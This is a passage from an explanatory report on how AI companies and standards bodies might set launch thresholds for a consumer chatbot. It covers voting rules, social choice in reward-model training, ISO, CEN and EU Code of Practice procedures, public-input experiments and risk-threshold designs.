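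List and Pettit give a formula for the last of these. If there are *k* connected propositions, a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* on each guarantees a consistent result. The launch rule has three propositions, so the panel would need more than two-thirds, which is four votes out of five. In the three-reviewer case no majority exceeds two-thirds, so the panel decides nothing.

Voting on the reasons is usually better for a launch because the company can explain the decision and apply the same reasons to its next product. But it invites tactical voting. Reviewer B, who wants to launch, can get that result by denying that the output is a harm. The company can make this harder by having the panel vote on the definition of harm and the tolerable rate before testing, when nobody knows which answer will block the launch. The testers then measure the rate, and the result determines the decision.

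Even this may not satisfy everyone, because people disagree about which propositions are the reasons. A clinician might start from the view that the chatbot is unsafe for her patients and conclude that the rate must be too high. List and Pettit accept that there is no independent way to tell a premise from a conclusion. They also point out that groups can contradict themselves over time. For example, a party might vote for lower taxes in January and higher defense spending in June, then have to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A panel that approves criteria one at a time can have the same problem.

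### Which mistakes each voting rule makes

A panel can err by approving a bad product or by blocking a sound one. Suppose each of five voters backs 80% of sound products and 30% of bad ones, and that their errors are independent. If approval takes three votes, the panel blocks 6% of sound products and approves 16% of bad ones. If it takes four, the panel blocks 26% of sound products and approves 3% of bad ones. If it takes all five, the panel approves almost no bad products but blocks 67% of sound ones.

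These figures assume that everyone means the same thing by "bad", but the stakeholders in the chatbot dispute don't. The figures suit a factual question, such as whether the dose checker works, better than the question of whether friendly talk about MDMA is a harm. When stakeholders disagree about values, an "error" is a result that one side can't accept, and the voting rule determines which side that is.

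| Rule | Mistake it makes more likely | Who gains if the vote fails? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority | Launching something that is slightly good for most people and terrible for a few | With five votes and no abstentions, it can't fail; a tie benefits whoever likes the default |
| Supermajority to launch | Blocking a sound product | The child-safety group and others who prefer delay |
| A veto for each party | Blocking almost anything, including improvements | Whichever party is happiest with the default, since it can simply refuse |
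| Weighted votes | Repeating the mistakes of the party with the most weight | Whoever likes the default, often with the heavily weighted party deciding whether the vote fails |
| Votes only for those who bear the risk | Blocking products whose benefits go to other people | The company, if the decision returns to it when too few people vote |

What happens when a vote fails matters as much as the size of the majority required. If launch needs four votes out of five, a 3–2 vote in favor keeps the chatbot off the market. The chatbot would launch despite a 3–2 vote against it if four votes were needed to block it. A supermajority rule protects whatever happens when the vote fails, so it is not always cautious. Once the chatbot is on sale, requiring a supermajority to withdraw it protects the company. Requiring one for every update could keep a version with a dosing error in use while the panel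 argues about its replacement. One remedy is for approval to expire after, say, six months, so that the people who want to keep the product have to win a new vote.

Vetoes produce the same problem in a stronger form. The child-safety group would veto a chatbot that talks about drugs, and the civil-liberties group would veto one that doesn't. List and Pettit warn that a group that needs significant agreement for everything ends up in "a state of suspended animation". Veto holders can also trade their consent for something unrelated. The philosopher Allan Gibbard relaxed one condition of Arrow's theorem, requiring a group to be consistent about strict preferences but not about ties. The only procedures that meet Arrow's other conditions then give a veto to every member of some subgroup, which may have just one member. A veto makes most sense for a few severe harms that the parties have defined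 in advance, where wrongly blocking a launch is far less serious than wrongly approving one.

Weighted voting appeals to people who think clinicians know more about suicide than lawyers do. If the clinicians' answer counts three times, the median tolerance in the first example drops from 10 to 5. Conitzer and colleagues mention experience as a possible reason for unequal weights. They also suggest giving less weight to people who influence each other, since those people's opinions aren't fully independent.

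For a yes-or-no factual question, there is a formula for the best weights. If voters err independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand and both mistakes are equally costly, each voter's weight should be proportional to

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the chance that the voter is right. A clinician who is right 90% of the time should then get about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. On a panel with four such colleagues, she would outvote all of them together. That may be sensible when the question is whether a reply makes an overdose more likely. It is hard to justify when the question is how many overdoses are tolerable, because nothing in her training makes her right about that 90% of the time.

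It is hard to limit the vote to those who bear the risk, even if that seems fairest, because it is hard to say who they are. Suicidal users bear a risk, as do their families and fifteen-year-olds who gave a false birth date. The people most harmed by a missed referral may no longer be alive to vote. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that stakeholders who can't easily express preferences, such as small children, may need a representative, but the representative's own view of harm then affects the result. Voters who bear the risk also aren't always cautious. Adult users who want frank answers may accept a danger that falls mainly on teenagers.

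For the invented company, different voting rules suit different questions. A majority of clinicians could settle clinical facts, the tolerable rate could be the median of the rates the five parties propose, and each party could have a veto over one or two harms agreed in advance. Someone would still have to decide which questions are factual, and the parties may argue about that instead.

### Harms that some people see as private choices

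The civil-liberties group might object to voting at all on what an adult discusses with a chatbot. Amartya Sen formalized this objection in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), showing that respecting everyone's private choices can conflict with respecting a preference that everybody shares.

Suppose the chatbot has an optional "frank mode" for talking about drugs, which Ana dislikes and Ben wants. The three possibilities are that only Ana uses it, only Ben uses it, or nobody does.

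- Ana's ranking is nobody, then Ana, then Ben. She thinks Ben is easily influenced, so she would rather sit through the conversations herself than have him do it.
- Ben's ranking is Ana, then Ben, then nobody. He thinks she needs a frank conversation more than he does.

If Ana controls her own setting, "nobody" must beat "Ana". If Ben controls his, "Ben" must beat "nobody". But both prefer "Ana" to "Ben", so a rule that respects unanimous preferences must put "Ana" above "Ben". The group ranking is then a cycle in which each possibility loses to another.

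The conflict arises because each person has preferences about the other's settings. If the company ignores those preferences, Ben uses frank mode and Ana doesn't, which most people would probably find sensible. Philosophers have proposed many other solutions and still disagree about how much the paradox matters.

This suggests that the panel should ask voters why they object to an output. The child-safety group's objection to making drug use look normal may partly be a view about how other adults should live, which is a weak reason to overrule Ben. But the group also expects teenagers to use the chatbot, and a fifteen-year-old's overdose is clearly not Ben's private business. A company could let adults choose frank mode and still put the age checks to a vote. Ben's own case would be harder to decide if he has a history of addiction, because the clinicians don't think his choice is always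 free.

Conitzer and colleagues consider a broader version of this solution, in which different groups have different AI systems. They warn that this may divide people unnecessarily and that the systems may come into conflict. Separate systems also don't help when a group's choice puts people outside the group at risk.

### Voting rules inside AI training

Companies already combine people's judgments when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should openly choose how to combine these judgments, using social choice theory, the study of collective decisions.

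They proposed several ways to combine stakeholders' views. A jury could rank the possible replies to each prompt, and a voting rule could turn those rankings into one ranking for training. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict how different people would rate a reply, and the developer could combine the predictions for a representative population. Or the chatbot could simulate a vote each time it answers. They expected these methods to lead to fairer systems, better answers to factual questions and wider public acceptance, but their paper argues for a research program and doesn't test the methods.

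According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the usual way of training a reward model works like a Borda count. In an idealized case with unlimited data, it ranks each reply by the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This favors replies that nearly everyone finds acceptable over replies that divide people. That could suit the child-safety group, but it may produce a bland chatbot that the civil-liberties group finds useless. Many developers first replace each set of judgments with the majority's choice, which turns the method into a different voting rule that ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win.

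A reward model that scores replies by Borda count has that method's weaknesses. A reply's score can change because the sample happens to contain many near-copies of another reply. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, with certain simplified reward models, every rater can prefer one reply to another while the trained model ranks them the other way around. The model has to fit all the comparisons with a limited set of features, and it may get the unanimous one wrong to fit the others. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

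The comparisons also don't measure how much people care. If half the raters choose each reply, they may all be indifferent, or they may be two groups with strong and opposite views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person instead of one can be enough to tell these cases apart. A launch panel could do something similar by asking each party what it would give up to get its way, although the parties would again have a reason to exaggerate.

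One proposed way to resolve cycles is to choose at random, with probabilities that no alternative can beat on average. For the five parties' rankings of the launch options, this "maximal lottery" gives full release a 60% chance and the other two options 20% each. Randomness is reasonable when a chatbot can give different answers to a contested question on different days. It would be much harder to justify a random launch decision to a bereaved parent.

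Researchers have started to treat voting rules as part of training design. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the implicit voting rule in current methods and its problems, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) looks for ways to make training satisfy chosen conditions. But all this work concerns which replies a model should prefer, and even a perfectly fair rule for that would not settle whether the finished product is safe enough to release.

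### Votes on actual launches

As far as public reporting shows, no developer puts its launches to a stakeholder vote. OpenAI has called for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI, and Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, thinks the idea deserves serious consideration. But OpenAI's published launch procedure gives outsiders no vote.

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials make these decisions without political accountability. She quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's agency. That is a statement of risk tolerance, and Austin objects that nobody elected him to make it. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would have a citizens'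 assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, set the pace of development.

A company has good reasons to hesitate before making a stakeholder vote binding. It would still be responsible for a bad launch, and the groups with time to take part may not represent the people who use the product. An advisory vote would be easier to try. The invented company could collect the five tolerances in writing before testing, then publish them with the median and the threshold it chose. If it set the threshold at 40 when the median was 10, it would have to explain the difference.

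## Reaching consensus in standards bodies and public panels

The hypothetical company could keep its five parties negotiating until nobody objects strongly enough to stop a proposal, rather than asking them to vote. Standards bodies work roughly this way and vote late in the process. AI companies and researchers have also asked members of the public for their views and looked for positions that opposing groups share. Both methods have produced agreement about AI, but mostly on procedures and general principles, so the company usually still has to decide how much harm to accept.

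### How ISO and IEC agree on a standard

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards organizations, such as DIN in Germany. Those that commit to working on a committee are its P-members (the P stands for "participating"). In their rules for committees, ISO/IEC (2026) set out five main steps:

1. **Proposal.** Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve a new project, and at least four or five, depending on the committee's size, must promise experts.
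2. **Drafting.** A working group of experts writes a first text. Experts whom a country appoints speak for themselves and not for the country.
3. **Comments.** The committee circulates the draft, usually for eight weeks, and has to respond to every comment. It repeats this until the chair judges that there is consensus.
4. **National ballot.** All the national organizations have 12 weeks to vote.
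5. **Final ballot.** If the committee makes technical changes after the first ballot, the members normally vote again, this time within six weeks. Nobody can make technical changes after that.

ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but agreement doesn't have to be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide whose interests are concerned and whether an objector represents an important part of them. They must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection. If they can't, they can record it and carry on, and the objector can appeal.

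This gives the chair a lot of power. Suppose the civil-liberties group keeps objecting that the chatbot refuses too many lawful questions. The chair has to negotiate with the group if he or she considers it an important interest, but can otherwise note the objection in the minutes and move on.

In either ballot, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments don't count. Suppose 20 P-members vote for a draft, 7 vote against and nobody else votes. The draft fails because 26% of the votes are against it. If one of the seven gave only a moral objection, its vote wouldn't count and the draft would pass by 20 to 6. A country that objects to the values behind a standard therefore has to make a technical objection for its vote to count, for instance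 by criticizing the definition of harm.

### The European rules

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint committee on AI writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Under the rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026), a draft standard goes through a 12-week public enquiry with a vote, then an eight-week formal vote. The committee can skip the formal vote if the first vote succeeds and the technical content hasn't changed. Under CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, members can only approve, disapprove or abstain, so they can't approve a draft on condition that the text changes.

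| Body | Votes needed in favor | Further condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO and IEC | At least two-thirds of P-members' votes | No more than a quarter of all votes are against |
| CEN | At least 55% of members' votes | The countries in favor have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting |
| CENELEC | More than half of members' votes | At least 71% of the weighted votes are in favor |

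When the European Commission has requested a standard, as it has for the AI Act, officials count the votes twice. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* describes one count of all members and another of "Blue-type" members, who come mainly from EU countries. The standard passes if the Blue-type members approve it, even if the full membership rejects it. If only the full membership approves it, the organization's technical board looks for a consensus, and if there is none, the Blue-type members decide.

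Under the population rule, Germany, France and the Netherlands could together block an AI standard that every other EU country supported, because they have more than 35% of the EU's population. At ISO, three votes out of 27 would fall far short of blocking one. Neither system gives users, parents or patients a vote, so they must rely on whatever consultation their national organization runs.

### What the AI standards leave open

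None of the three best-known documents on managing AI risk sets a tolerable level of harm.

| Document | Who sets the tolerable level? | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | The organization | Published in December 2023; auditors can certify companies against it |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | The organization, within any limits set by law | Voluntary; version 1.0 dates from January 2023 |
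| prEN 18228, the European standard on AI risk management | The provider of the AI system | Draft |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to define its own risk criteria, assess its AI systems against them and consider the consequences for people and society. A certificate therefore means that a company has a working process for managing risk. A parent can't tell from it whether the company tolerates 1 or 100 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations.

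The list of possible harms in NIST's framework is open to political dispute. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If a company takes its definition of harm from such a framework, a new government may change that definition.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), comes closest to dealing with the problem. It would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has separate sections on criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The wording about risk levels closely follows ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, so leaving the levels open is normal in product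 safety and not a special favor to AI companies.

According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the draft went out for enquiry in May 2026 and has a listed publication date of March 30, 2027. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German enquiry closed only on November 11, so the text may still change.

A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. Its formal vote closed on June 11, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). On October 19 the Commission announced that it had published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. It is the first harmonized standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems. A company that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 concerns how a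 provider organizes its work, which is again easier to agree on than an acceptable number of overdoses.

Requiring developers to write down their criteria would still be an improvement, given how badly they did on risk tolerance in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues. If the product team had to publish its tolerance of 100 per 10,000, the child-safety group could at least challenge that number.

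### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

The EU needed detailed rules for general-purpose AI models sooner than its standards bodies could write them, so it tried another process. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, describe how the Commission's AI Office ran it over eleven months. Thirteen independent experts led the writing of a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives companies one way to comply with the AI Act. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on the text in workshops and in writing, across four versions. (AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) puts the number who gave input at over 1,400. Its author was one of them.)

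The participants never voted on the text. The experts decided which comments to accept, so they had even more discretion than the chair of a standards committee.

The list of risks that every company had to assess changed during drafting. The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination, along with risks such as cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI. The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested. The final version, from July 2025, names four risks that companies must always address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they judge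 for themselves whether their models pose any.

There is one good legal reason for the shorter list. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs emphasize that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination fits this poorly, because even a weak model that sorts job applications can discriminate. Readers of the final list could easily conclude that discrimination matters less than a cyberattack, but the argument is only about which law should deal with discrimination.

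The final text also weakened whistleblower protection, replacing the provisions in earlier drafts with only a reference to an existing EU directive. Soder and Prović think the directive probably wouldn't protect employees in the US. The chairs asked for a dedicated reporting channel in their statement. A launch panel should also be free to publish what it wanted but didn't get.

Like the standards, the code lets companies decide how much risk to tolerate. Companies must define their criteria in advance, but AI Frontiers notes that they still decide which risks are acceptable. Putting a risk on the compulsory list also doesn't guarantee that a company will set tiers for it. Harmful manipulation is on the list, but OpenAI has no tiers for it.

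### Asking the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran in 2023. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, helped write principles for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

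The software sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement, which favored statements that both groups accepted. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other accept a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the rates are 99% and 40%, it scores only 0.40, although most participants support it. The method therefore protects the smaller group better than a majority vote does.

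About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each version. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests and was about as good at language and mathematics as the other.

Of two statements that dropped out, one put the common good ahead of individual rights and the other put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The child-safety and civil-liberties groups have a similar dispute. If the invented company used this method to define harm, the agreed clauses would survive and most of the disputed ones would disappear, leaving a popular document with no guidance on MDMA.

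In 2025, for *Collective alignment*, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to sensitive prompts and explain their rankings. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI proposed changes to it, and its staff adopted some, postponed some and rejected others.

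Participants were fairly relaxed about political content tailored to particular groups, for example, but OpenAI rejected that change because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Participants also tended to accept erotic content for consenting adults. OpenAI replied that this matched its intended policy but needed more research and product work. It later planned an adult option for ChatGPT but postponed it more than once, as described earlier, so public support was not enough for a launch.

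The choice of replies can limit what such a study finds. If all four replies share the same cautious outlook, participants can only say which cautious reply they like best. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the replies of 21 language models. People's preferences varied much more than the models' replies did.

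Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" is an AI system for finding agreement through discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on more than 5,000 people in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the top statements from a simulated election. Members criticized the winner, and the system revised it.

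Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people. But the human mediators were other participants, not professionals, and 56% is a modest lead. Liking a statement doesn't commit anyone to a decision. The five parties might all endorse a paragraph about "respecting adults while protecting the vulnerable" and still differ by a factor of a hundred on how many harmful outputs to tolerate.

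In 2023, Meta and Stanford University ran a Community Forum on chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US. Participants read briefing materials, discussed them in small groups and questioned experts, and organizers surveyed them before and after. Majorities in each country thought it was acceptable for chatbots to use past conversations to improve their replies if people knew about it. This finding is useful to designers, but it does not specify a threshold for launch.

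None of these exercises is known to have changed a launch criterion. Their clearest effects were on how companies want their models to behave. Anthropic added a principle about disability rights from its experiment to the constitution for Claude 3, and OpenAI edited its Model Spec. Such changes may affect launches indirectly, because testers often check whether a model follows its rules. But nobody seems to have asked participants what failure rate should stop a release, and they never specified one.

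### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who disagree about fundamental values can often agree on a particular result. Judges routinely do this because they have many cases to decide and colleagues with different philosophies. Agreeing only on the result saves time, and the side that loses a case doesn't have to give up its deepest convictions.

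The panel might never have approved the chatbot's crisis-referral rule, for example, if it had insisted on one shared reason. The child-safety group supports the rule because teenagers will use the chatbot, and the clinicians because they want suicidal users to reach a person. The civil-liberties group can accept a phone number that users are free to ignore. The lawyers expect a court to ask about the rule, and the product team doesn't want users to die.

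The parties may disagree again when a case arises that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose a suicidal user reads the phone number, declines to call and asks to keep talking. The clinicians want the chatbot to offer help again a few minutes later. The civil-liberties group thinks the chatbot should accept an adult's answer, and the product team worries the user will leave if the chatbot nags him. Their agreement can't settle this because they never agreed on what the referral was for. Sunstein accepted that people sometimes need a deeper theory to treat similar cases consistently, and that an agreement can be wrong.

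He also described the opposite situation, in which people agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Everyone can support the European draft standard's "objective criteria for risk acceptability", for example, because each company will fill in the criteria later. For a launch, agreement on specific rules is more useful, since testers can apply them immediately. The parties should also list the cases they knowingly left open, such as the user who says no, so that an engineer doesn't end up settling them alone.

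### Objections to consensus

Critics complain that industry dominates the writing of standards. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that of the 143 members it examined on the joint European committee on AI, 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Defenders can correctly reply that national organizations cast the votes and that companies know how their systems work. But a ballot can only accept or reject a text after the experts have chosen its definitions, so balanced membership matters most during drafting.

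One remedy is to reserve positions for different interests. In November 2026, the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This guarantees civil society a hearing at the forum, though the forum only advises the Commission.

Taking part also takes money and time. Soder and Prović note that participation fees can keep smaller groups out of standards bodies. Reading a draft can be expensive too, with DIN's edition of the draft risk management standard starting at €173.40. CEN-CENELEC's rules discourage members from sharing working documents with outsiders, so outsiders may not see a text until its main choices have been made. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that transparency has become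 an official concern. Open consultation on the EU's code removed some of these barriers, but a small charity may manage to comment on only one version, while a company with a policy department can comment on all of them.

The complaint about vague wording is harder to answer. Phrases like "acceptable risk" often survive because each side reads its own meaning into them. The best defense of such wording is that a general standard has to cover many kinds of product, and a limit on missed crisis referrals would be irrelevant to software that sorts job applications. That reason for leaving out a number doesn't apply to the invented company's launch criteria, which cover only one chatbot.

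Public panels face the opposite problem, because they can be specific but have no power. Soder and Prović warn of tokenism, in which a company or government includes people only for show. The EU's code requires companies to describe whether outside input influences their decisions to proceed, but a company can answer that it doesn't. Like the five parties' vote, a public panel could stay advisory, as long as the company promised beforehand to ask the panel for a number and publish it. Panelists are also more likely to spend a weekend debating their number if they know it will appear next to the company's.

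## Turning judgements into a threshold

The invented company now has five tolerances, from 1 to 100 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations, with a median of 10. Testers can't use any of them until they know what the limit applies to, whether a good result on one harm can make up for a bad result on another, how many conversations to test, and how far below the limit the result has to be. Each of these choices can change whether the same chatbot passes or fails.

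### Six rules for one chatbot

Suppose the chatbot gives 8 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations. The company's older chatbot gives 9, and the rival product that most users would otherwise choose gives 7. Adding a dose checker would reduce the 8 to 5 at little cost.

| Form of threshold | Rule for the chatbot | Verdict | Whose view it favors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute probability of harm | At most 5 harmful replies per 10,000 | Don't launch | The child-safety group's, because benefits to other users don't count |
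| Capability threshold | Extra safeguards if it can plan drug use as well as a pharmacist could | Launch once the safeguards are in place | The lawyers', because a test can show whether the company complied |
| No worse than an earlier or reference system | At most the older chatbot's 9 | Launch | The product team's, because its own record becomes the standard |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Every safeguard whose cost isn't out of all proportion to its benefit | Add the dose checker first | The clinicians', because they know what else the company could do |
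| Benefits exceed risks | More help than harm overall | Launch, on most ways of counting | The civil-liberties group's, because satisfied adults far outnumber injured users |
| Marginal risk | At most 2 more harmful replies per 10,000 than the rival | Launch | The product team's, because a rival's failures excuse its own |

The number can matter more than the form. An absolute limit of 100 would suit the product team very well.

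Capability thresholds make sense for harms that only a very capable model can cause, such as help with designing a weapon. For wrong doses, they would flag the wrong models, since a weaker model probably makes more mistakes. Crossing a capability threshold also doesn't necessarily stop a launch. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss an even cruder proxy, the amount of computation used to train a model, but they would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

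The "as low as reasonably practicable" rule comes from a British workplace safety law of 1974. A company has to keep reducing risk until the cost of the next safeguard would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Critics complain that the rule is vague, makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation. For the chatbot, stakeholders would argue about what counts as a cost. The dose checker is cheap, but if it blocks 200 correct answers for every wrong one it catches, the civil-liberties group would call that disproportionate.

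Weighing benefits against risks requires a common unit, and shipping regulators have tried to find one. They calculated aviation's benefit per death, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue leaves out many social benefits, such as scientific advances. It would also leave out the benefit to a suicidal user who calls a helpline and cancels his subscription. And it would count as a benefit the monthly fees from a lonely user whom the chatbot has made to feel guilty about leaving.

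Koessler and colleagues recommend stating marginal risk as an absolute increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also warn against including competitors' expected future products in the baseline. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

### Where other industries get their numbers

British nuclear regulators use two limits. If a plant exposes a member of the public to an annual risk of death above one in 10,000, that risk is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. A risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. This might suit the chatbot's parties, because the child-safety group would get a maximum risk that no amount of benefit can raise, and the product team would get a level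 of risk below which nobody can demand more safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways in which regulators choose such numbers. Some look at the risks people already accept, for instance by driving. Some look at the risks of industries with similar benefits, as US nuclear regulators did with coal power. A few carry out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. But most seem to have reviewed and copied others' limits, which may be why so many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year.

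Industries and countries agree much less on accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. A company that borrows its threshold from another industry can therefore choose among accepted limits that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

A limit also needs a unit. Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. The chatbot's parties gave their tolerances per 10,000 conversations, which makes the tolerances look small. Someone who has one conversation a day, with the same independent risk each time, has a 31% chance of getting at least one harmful reply in a year if the rate is 10 per 10,000 conversations, and about a 4% chance if it is 1 per 10,000. The product team would probably have proposed a lower number than 100 if the company had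 asked about users instead of conversations.

The limit can also differ between groups of people. US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. The company could likewise set a lower limit for conversations in which the user seems to be a minor or mentions suicide. But the chatbot would first have to detect those users, which is much harder than identifying a school, especially when a minor has given a false birth date.

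### For and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues call a limit on the probability and severity of harm a "risk threshold", and give five arguments for using one:

- It concerns harm to society directly, so it can't stop a harmless model merely because the model is capable.
- It can put different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company doesn't spend heavily on a small risk and neglect a larger one.
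- It ties the risk estimate to a decision, so the company can't simply file the estimate away.
- It fixes the acceptable level in advance, before anyone has a reason to decide that the result is good enough.
- It leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, which matters when the technology is changing quickly.

The second argument is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, a company could estimate risks and spend its safety budget consistently without setting a threshold.

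The main argument they consider against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, experts don't understand how the models fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about terrorists. Another objection is that a general-purpose model has too many effects for its developer to foresee or be responsible for them all. They accept this concern but reply that courts already handle it by limiting which consequences a person is liable for, and a threshold could do the same by covering only direct harms.

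A third problem is that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. This weakens the fourth argument in favor, because a company that can't adjust the limit afterwards can still adjust the estimate. Outside assessors would help. Splitting the estimate would also help. If one assessor judged how likely an attacker is to acquire a biological weapon and another judged how likely the attacker is to release it, neither could easily control the combined estimate.

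Finally, people find it very hard to agree on an acceptable level because it means putting a value on a life. One reply is that companies already make this judgment, without stating it, whenever they release a model. That is a good reason to write the level down, but it doesn't help anyone choose the level.

On balance, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mostly on those when making decisions. For now, crossing a risk threshold should inform the decision but not determine it. For example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to stop the launch.

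Their advice is for the most capable models and for dangers such as biological weapons. A consumer chatbot's bad replies are common enough to count. What happens to the user afterwards is still uncertain, but the same indirect method works. Suppose the parties agree that the chatbot may put at most one user in hospital per million conversations. If one harmful reply in 1,000 leads to a hospital visit, the chatbot can give 10 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations. If one in 100 does, it can give only 1. So some of the tenfold gap between the lawyers and the child-safety group could come from disagreement about how often harmful replies lead to hospital visits, which a study of what users do after bad advice could narrow.

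### Averages and gates

Most launches involve several harms, each with its own limit. To compare them, testers can divide each result by its limit, so that anything above 1 is a failure:

| Harm | Result as a share of its limit |
| --- | --- |
| Missed crisis referrals | 0.2 |
| Sexual content shown to apparent minors | 0.3 |
| Dangerously wrong doses | 1.6 |
| Average | 0.7 |

An average of 0.7 passes comfortably, but separate gates stop the launch because the chatbot exceeds the limit on dangerous doses by 60%. Averaging lets good crisis referrals offset dangerous doses, even though those referrals don't help the people who take the doses.

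Adding risks together makes more sense when the harm is the same. US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, they replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. A launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million and 5 in a million for each of the others would fail the old rule but pass the new one. That seems fair, since a bystander has little reason to care which of the three kills him. Crisis referrals and needless refusals are much harder to add up because they harm different people in different ways.

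Each added gate also makes it more likely that a sound chatbot will be blocked by chance. If it would fail each gate 5% of the time, ten independent gates would block it about 40% of the time. The company should reserve gates for harms that a good result elsewhere can't offset, and include at least one for needless refusals.

### China's pass rates

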